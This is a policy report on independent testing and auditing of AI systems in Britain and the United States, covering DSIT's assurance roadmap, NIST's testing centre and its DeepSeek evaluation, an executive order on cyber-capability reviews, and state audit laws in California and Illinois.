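UK AISI studies security risks from advanced AI, so another organisation has to test the hospital assistant. DSIT set out its plan for that work in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025. The department counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down.

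The figure of 524 probably overstates how many outside testers a hospital could choose from. DSIT also cites an earlier estimate of 161 British assurance firms and says independent assessors are a relatively small part of the market.

Customers also struggle to tell which firms are good. In September 2025, people could get certificates in AI assurance, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. DSIT cited World Privacy Forum research finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could lead to harm. Testing firms struggled to find skilled staff and to get enough information from the companies they were assessing.

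DSIT considered three ways to improve quality:

- **Certify or register professionals.** Individual assessors would prove their skills, as teachers and lawyers do, and customers could look for firms that employ them. This needs courses and qualifications that mostly don't exist yet.
- **Certify processes.** A firm could earn a quality mark for its method of, say, auditing for bias. Customers would know what they were buying, and a mark that follows international standards could help firms sell abroad. But the process can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, certification took an average of six months to a year.
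- **Accredit firms.** Approval from UKAS could also help firms sell abroad, but they offer such different services that it would be difficult to write requirements for all of them, and few suitable standards exist.

The plan did not cover certification of AI products themselves.

DSIT started with professionals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Testers are still working out the best methods, and a quality mark for one of them could suggest that experts agree when they don't. A mark also makes it harder for a firm to switch to a better method, whereas a trained person can learn the new one. DSIT had a model to follow in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity. BCS, the professional body for computing, had also already called for a register of AI assurance professionals.

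Singapore faced the same lack of standards but chose to accredit firms anyway. It had its first accredited firms 13 months after DSIT published the roadmap, and a hospital there can look up what each one is accredited to test. A hospital would learn less from a British certificate, because a well-qualified auditor can still work for a firm with poor test data or too little time. DSIT's caution has the advantage of not giving official approval to a method before anyone knows how many faults it misses.

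### Credentials before methods

Two months before the roadmap, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) examined whether making AI assurance a profession would improve it. The researchers worked for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. They interviewed 15 people with experience of auditing or evaluating AI, writing standards, or running training and certification.

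The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance is meant to check claims about an AI system's performance and risks. They also agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, legal understanding and risk management experience, but not on how much of each or how to apply them in practice. Some welcomed standards because they would make the work clearer and more consistent, while others had found that they restrict what an assessor looks at. Most relevant to DSIT's plan, the interviewees warned that certified people might still work so differently that the quality of assurance hardly improves, and they disagreed about who should issue the certificates.

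Groves and colleagues concluded that the field must settle its scope, required skills and core practices to become a profession. They recommended certificates with separate tracks, so that someone who assesses hospital systems could qualify in different subjects from someone who audits a bank. This partly addresses the problem of unsettled methods, because a general course in risk management could start now and a track on testing medical chatbots could follow once people know how to test them well.

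Fifteen interviews can show where practitioners disagree, but not whether certified assessors find more faults than uncertified ones. Some interviewees presumably earn their living from assurance and would benefit from a larger market. Their doubts about certificates are more persuasive because they had little to gain by expressing them.

In the roadmap, DSIT decided to delay the certificate because it thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body. It planned to bring together a consortium that, in its first year, would write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different jobs require, and list the information that assessors need from their clients. A certificate or register would come later, probably starting with AI auditors, whose work is relatively mature.

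This order makes sense for the code of ethics. An assessor can promise to declare conflicts of interest and keep patient data confidential without knowing the best way to test a chatbot. The list of skills is harder because it will go out of date as the methods change, so certificates based on it will need regular renewal.

A code might also have to address who pays the assessor. Groves and colleagues reserve the term "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review. By their definition, a firm hired by the hospital assistant's vendor is a second party, even if DSIT's roadmap would count it as part of a trusted third-party market.

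### Progress by late 2026

BCS chairs the consortium, which launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association techUK, describes the division of work. BCS leads on professional standards, and techUK runs a group that represents companies. UK AISI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, lead the work on innovation and measurement, which involves a new AI Centre for Measurement.

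The measurement work could matter more than the certificate because it is the part most likely to produce methods that assessors can learn. In late 2026 the consortium was only about halfway through its first year and still had the three tasks DSIT set in the roadmap, so the certificate was some way off. DSIT also set aside £11 million for new ways of assessing highly capable AI, and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026.

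UKAS had started work earlier on accrediting the firms that certify AI companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Its assessors watch these certifiers at work. According to UKAS, by September 2025 seven certifiers, including BSI, the British standards body, were close to accreditation and 12 more were applying. UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Accreditation should make certificates under the standard more reliable, though a hospital would still need a separate test of the assistant itself.

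Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose to connect the two halves of the British system. UK AISI would help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS would approve the firms that meet them. The result would resemble Singapore's scheme, except that separate bodies would write the requirements and approve the firms, so the approving body would not be applying its own rules. The proposal has drawbacks, which they recognise. It would need a political decision to widen UK AISI's remit, and the institute's technical staff are already its scarcest resource. Engineers who help write requirements for private testers would have less time to test frontier models, which no private firm in Britain can examine on the same terms.

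## The United States government: federal testing at NIST

The US counterpart to UK AISI has about one-eighth of its budget and relies on developers to share their unreleased models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2026 President Trump ordered classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, but put the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models are dangerous enough for closer review. NIST has only a consulting role.

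### Three names and five agreements

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then the federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts call more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

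The centre cannot require developers to hand over models, so it relies on agreements with them for access. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements let the government test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may also supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so the centre can measure a model's full ability.

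The first two agreements did not provide for publishing any results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public therefore learns most from the centre's reports on Chinese models. Many of these models are open-weight, so the centre can test them without the developer's permission. Trump's AI Action Plan also directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, according to NIST.

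### An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the centre tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) compared it with three American models on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table shows six of the benchmarks and two of the American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

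| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Work out abstract patterns | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
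| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro came close to the American models on the last three benchmarks but fell well behind on the first three, which DeepSeek's report does not include. DeepSeek reported results on par with those of American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

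Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain some of the gap. The centre wrote PortBench itself and had not published it, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. But the hacking challenges came from a university's training platform, so secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap. Another possible reason is that the science and mathematics tests were too easy to separate the best models.

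To combine the results, CAISI used a statistical method from school testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates one ability score per model, θ, and one difficulty score per task, δ. The chance of success is then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescaled the ability scores so that an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

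The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI scored and ran the tests. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so a government worried mainly about cyberattacks might prefer the hacking score alone. CAISI also capped how much text a model could process on the software and hacking tasks. UK AISI found that such limits change results, so a higher cap could have widened or narrowed the gap.

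The centre took sensible precautions against error and selective reporting. It ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond result to check its setup. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It used Inspect, UK AISI's free software, for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

An American government laboratory has an interest in finding that Chinese models lag behind, and outsiders could not rerun PortBench to check. However, the centre also reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks used to compare costs.

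The centre's July report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also covered safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American comparison models. GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) warns that anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

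### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary review process: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). For a developer that takes part, the process should work like this:

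1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government measures the model's cyber capabilities with the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether they reach the threshold, after consulting CISA, White House officials and others.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
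4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. They could include companies that run power grids or other critical infrastructure.
5. The developer decides when to release the model to everyone else. The order does not authorise any requirement for a licence or government permission.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The final version also added the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to the list of those to consult.

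The NSA is a reasonable choice for this work because the best test of whether a model can break into networks may reveal how the government itself breaks into them. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Being able to help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify a model, so testing for that danger still depends on NIST's agreements and the companies' own checks.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, identified other gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets.

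Developers may still find it hard to refuse. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn clients of the law firm Skadden that companies outside the process could be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. The administration has also shown that it will compel developers to act. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

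Another weakness is that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process is well placed to catch a mistake. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes giving part of the work to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and the developers don't pay them. Liu also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

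The proposal would bring in a second group of experts without exposing the benchmark. However, these centres work under contracts with the Department of Defense (the Department of War's statutory name), which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the developers, but they would be checking the judgement of a department they work for.

### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measures the framework would use or when companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to an official, the work had met its deadline and talks on next steps were under way.

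The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Large AI companies had already read it, but the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that groups on both the left and right were calling for publication. Knowing the rules lets large companies plan release dates around them, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess.

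Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. By 15 September it had received 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration reached an agreement with the non-profit that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

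There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government considers most useful. Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify. Publishing who may apply, how long a review takes and how a developer can challenge a decision would reveal nothing about the tests. A secret procedure also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies equally.

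### A small centre close to the White House

In November the Associated Press described NIST's centre as short of money and without a permanent leader, and put its funding at $10 million a year (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). If each employee cost $200,000, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. Stein and colleagues estimated that the United States might need hundreds of public staff to audit AI.

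The centre also had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days into the job. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

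The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The dispute began in June, when Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He argued that publication helps America stay ahead in AI (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

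If there was such an order, it did not stop all of the centre's work. The centre released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and two documents under the CAISSI name. One is a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

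Khanna made a more specific complaint in August, that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026). This fits the published record better than a complete halt does. The loss is still serious, because a government office that buys a Chinese model may care as much about political bias as about coding skill. The recent publications mostly concern Chinese models and testing methods, so the public can learn little from them about how American models perform.

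Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that access to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

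The second view is plausible because UK AISI's closeness to ministers helped it get a warning to the prime minister. But UK AISI also publishes unflattering results about major developers, which gives outsiders some way to notice if ministers start to interfere. The American centre would be easier to trust if it published results for American models on a fixed schedule. Informal reporting is a particular problem because it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

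The centre had still not received more money by November. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would authorise $100 million for it, but the bill had little chance of passing in that Congress. In June a procedural rule blocked an attempt to add more funding to another bill, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that at least one developer would welcome a stronger federal tester, though it may also suggest that OpenAI doesn't expect the tester to be very strict. Other federal bills would give some of the work to private evaluators.

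### Tests designed with Scale AI

In 2025, while its name still included the word "safety", the centre agreed to share testing work with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing services to AI developers. The centre and Scale's research laboratory would together design evaluations in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale would run them for any developer that wanted to take part, and the developer would choose whether to share the results with the government.

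Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be expensive and slow. The argument is strongest for routine tests such as coding benchmarks. A small developer could test its model once and send the results to AI safety institutes in several countries.

The weakness is that developers control which results the government sees, so a company could share a good score and keep a bad one private. A second problem is that Scale would be testing companies that might buy its data. The government could reduce both problems by requiring developers to register each test in advance and by rerunning a few tests itself. Scale's announcement mentions neither safeguard.

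### Grading models on withheld data

A different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Outside organisations submit datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests every model on the same data with the same measures. Developers never see the data, so they cannot train on it.

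The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). The programme started with results from one model. NIST (2026) plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks or datasets, as capacity and interest allow. A public leaderboard will name each model and show its scores and their uncertainty.

This could eventually help a hospital choose an AI assistant. The hospital could contribute its dosing cases and see how the leading models compare without building a testing laboratory. In the early phases, however, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. A good score would apply only to the model, not to the hospital's whole application.

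NIST's *FAQs* caution that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new data, and that a score is not a government endorsement. NIST will protect the submitted data and models as controlled information, which should reassure a hospital or a developer with trade secrets, but outsiders will have to trust the answer key without checking it. NIST could address this by asking a second group of experts to check a sample of each dataset before ranking any models.

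## American states: registering and designating private evaluators

California will approve private AI evaluators but does not require anyone to hire one. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year but does not approve the auditors. California's law began as a version of an older proposal in which companies would buy their regulation from private firms.

### Regulatory markets

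Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed licensing private firms to regulate AI companies in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wants, license the regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would write the detailed rules, check that their clients follow them and compete for business. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw a licence.

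For the hospital assistant, a government might decide that no more than one answer in 10,000 may contain a dangerous dosing error. One private regulator might send every client new test cases each month, while another might monitor live conversations. The vendor could choose either regulator, and the government would only need to know whether each regulator's clients met the target.

The argument for regulatory markets is that governments struggle to hire enough engineers and their rules go out of date, while companies that regulate themselves have the engineers but were not elected to decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable, and private regulators could earn money by finding better or cheaper ways to keep risk within that limit. Several countries could also license the same regulator, so companies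 would not have to follow different rules in each one.

The proposal assumes that the government can measure the outcomes it cares about. This is possible for dosing errors, though expensive. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 answers contains a dangerous error, someone would have to check about 30,000 answers and find none. For a frontier model the assumption mostly fails, because the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that has not happened. A lenient regulator and a strict one could both have perfect records until the first catastrophe.

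A regulatory market also needs a government that notices when private regulators compete by being lenient. This requires public staff who understand the tests, so using private regulators would save the state less on expertise than it first appears. The market also needs enough customers. With only a few frontier developers, a private regulator that lost one client could lose a large part of its income.

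### How SB 813 changed

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 came close to this design in 2025. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that year's version would have had California's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to present a plan for keeping risks from the AI it certified to an acceptable level, including the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and models acting autonomously. An MRO could have certified models and applications, and would have had to decertify any that no longer met its requirements.

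Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have come with a legal benefit. If a patient sued the vendor of a certified hospital assistant over a wrong dose, the court would have presumed that the vendor had taken reasonable care, and the patient would have had to rebut that presumption. This would have given vendors a strong reason to buy certification even though no law required it. They would also have had a reason to look for the most lenient MRO, which could have harmed patients, who had no say in the choice. The main protection against this would have been minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules written by the attorney general.

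By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption. MROs had become "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), and a new state commission would designate them, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The same analysis lists the non-profit Fathom as the bill's source. In the summer version, the commission would also have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for auditors to use, according to a California Assembly analysis. Having the commission write standards moved the bill further from Clark and Hadfield's proposal, because they wanted private regulators to invent the methods.

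Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both standards. The Senate accepted the final version by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

| | 2025 bill | Summer 2026 bill | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | Attorney general | New state commission | Government Operations Agency |
| Where the methods come from | Each MRO's plan, within state minimum requirements | Two standards written by the commission | Each IVO's proposal, judged against criteria that draw on existing standards |
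| Presumption of reasonable care | Yes | No | No |

### The law California enacted

The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, the application requirements and the procedures for suspending IVOs. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have skilled staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

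The deadline applies only to the rules, so California may not designate its first IVO until some time in 2028. Singapore named its first accredited firms five months after announcing its scheme. California's agency must first convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups should produce better criteria, but the process will take longer, and the engineers' employers will have an interest in the outcome.

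Once designated, an IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and any relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require it to report how many systems it assessed or how many faults it found. Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, the government would judge private regulators by results, whereas California will mostly see descriptions of how IVOs work. The agency could partly address this by asking for results in its designation criteria.

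The law's definitions could also leave a firm that only red-teams chatbots unsure whether it may apply to register as an IVO. The law defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. But it also lets an IVO register without conducting compliance audits.

Companies now have much less reason to hire an IVO than they would have had to hire an MRO. The law does not require it. If someone sues, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and a vendor could probably have shown a court such an audit even without the law.

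An audit can also hurt the company that paid for it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, warns that audit reports can become evidence in lawsuits and help regulators decide what to investigate. If the vendor of the hospital assistant ignored an IVO's report of dosing errors and a patient died six months later, the vendor would be in a worse position than if it had never asked for the audit.

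The remaining reasons are mostly commercial. A hospital could refuse to buy an assistant that no IVO has assessed, or an insurer could charge more to cover it. These reasons are fairly convincing for the hospital assistant, which has many competitors, but weaker for a frontier model that customers can't easily replace. Unless other laws start to require IVOs, the first IVOs may not have many clients.

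### A registry of auditors

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or perform a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors will pay an annual fee and display their registration number in advertisements. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

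Registration makes auditors identifiable and subjects them to rules of conduct, whereas designation under SB 813 is meant to show that an IVO has expertise. A hospital that found an auditor in the registry would know whom to complain about, but would still have to find out whether the auditor could test a medical chatbot.

The registry may not cover that kind of test. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. Under that definition, a firm that checks the assistant's doses only to help a hospital choose a product would not need to register.

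Legislators weakened the independence rules before the bill passed. An earlier version barred auditors from auditing a company they had worked for in the previous 12 months, and from working for it in the 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. It also bars them from auditing a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An auditor could therefore hope for a job offer during the audit and accept one soon afterwards.

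Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, because the state's Board of Accountancy already regulates them. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the AI audit law, the board must investigate. This makes sense when the violation is a hidden financial interest, but less sense when it is a badly designed test, which the board has no particular expertise in judging.

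The agency estimated that an earlier version of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law differs in many ways, and registration fees should cover some of the cost. But the upper figure equals the entire annual funding of the federal testing centre at NIST, so supervising private evaluators is not necessarily a cheap alternative to running tests.

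### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

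A developer qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that only builds a hospital assistant on someone else's model would normally fall outside the law. So would a large developer that trained an equally capable model with less computing power, which will become easier as training methods improve.

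The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does next, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. An auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. These rules cover harms where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

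The developer writes this framework itself. If it promises to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, but sets a very high threshold for concern, the auditor would check that the test took place and that the right people reviewed the result. The auditor would not have to rerun the test or judge whether the threshold was sensible, so a developer with a lax framework could pass. The audit is still useful, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a company skipped a promised test or ignored the result, but it does not replace an independent evaluation of the model. The developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, though it could truthfully report that they took no part.

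The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer chooses the auditor without needing a state agency's approval. Because the developer also pays the auditor, these rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it.

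The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these on site and may restrict copying or note-taking. These precautions make sense for documents about a model's dangerous abilities, but strict limits on notes would make it harder for an auditor to defend an unwelcome finding.

Within 30 days of receiving the finished report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The two state offices may ask for access to the report, but the developer can make the same redactions. The developer must keep the full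 version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

This is the weakest part of the law. There are good reasons not to publish a way around a model's safeguards, but an attorney general who must enforce the act should be able to read the evidence. Illinois could have let a few cleared officials read the full report, since it already exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from its freedom of information law.

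Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the act. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For the smallest developer covered, $1 million would be about 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity might worry a large developer more than the fine.

Illinois requires some developers to hire auditors but has not created a public body to approve those auditors. California has created such a body, but does not require developers to hire the IVOs it designates. Although neither law requires it, a developer could hire a California IVO for its Illinois audit, and the IVO's designation would help to show that it was competent.

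### Virginia, New York and Congress

The act in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only required the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. Some websites wrongly report that Virginia passed a law to license IVOs. The commission had to consider whether anyone could measure the risks, what other states were doing and how much a framework would cost. It had to look at licensing only if it recommended a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

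Separately from the IVO study, a different body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, made recommendations for AI regulation in October. News about the two is easy to confuse. Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, reports that Cliff Hayes, a member of Virginia's House of Delegates, expected the state to regulate AI in 2027.

New York chose to support testing directly, and in November 2026 it announced a state-backed testing centre at Binghamton University. The state already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require independent audits. A university centre could test open-weight models and ordinary applications without the developer's permission, and wouldn't depend on developers for fees. It could also train people who later work for private evaluators. Like the national institutes, though, it would need the developer's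 cooperation to examine the inside of a closed model.

In Congress, Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, first introduced the VET AI Act in 2024. The bill would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for companies that check their own AI and for independent evaluators. An advisory committee would recommend what qualifications those evaluators should have, and NIST would study whether existing firms have the necessary staff and facilities. Like the British plan, the bill would settle methods and skills before anyone issues certificates. But it would not require any company to undergo a test, so it would improve the supply of evaluators without creating much demand for them.

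The Obernolte–Trahan draft would authorise more money for NIST's centre, the government's own tester. MLex (2026) reports that Trahan also helped to introduce a bipartisan bill in July. If Congress passed both bills, one agency would test frontier models and write guidelines for private evaluators, and could use what it learned from testing to improve them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and saw California's laws as a sign of what other states, and possibly Congress, might do.

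### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, still opposed SB 813 after the August amendments. In a letter to McNerney, it argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine. Test methods are still developing, and official approval could favour some of them too early. The alliance also objected that the bill required no minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, so a weak firm could gain credibility from the state's approval.

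The alliance's other main worry was that California's criteria could diverge from international standards, even though companies sell the same software across states and countries. It also feared that mentioning audits in the law would pressure companies to buy them as protection against lawsuits. It preferred rules that require companies developing or deploying high-risk AI to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems.

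Sen. Jerry McNerney said California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He called the framework voluntary and flexible, and said it put into law a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. The state's requirements would ensure that IVOs have expertise, use credible methods and remain independent.

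The alliance is right that this promises more than the text guarantees. The law requires the agency to consider expertise and independence but lets it decide how much of each is enough. British officials had similar doubts about approving firms before good methods exist. The international standards the alliance prefers don't solve the problem yet, because the first one for testing generative AI was still a proposal in April 2026. Its other suggestion, impact assessments, would leave companies checking themselves. The fear that companies will feel forced to buy audits seems exaggerated, because the audits now offer so little legal protection.

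Fragmentation is a more serious concern, but so far the laws on frontier developers are fairly similar. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds, although New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer could reasonably build one compliance programme for all of them. Some details differ, such as the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 72 hours in Illinois and New York but 15 days in California.

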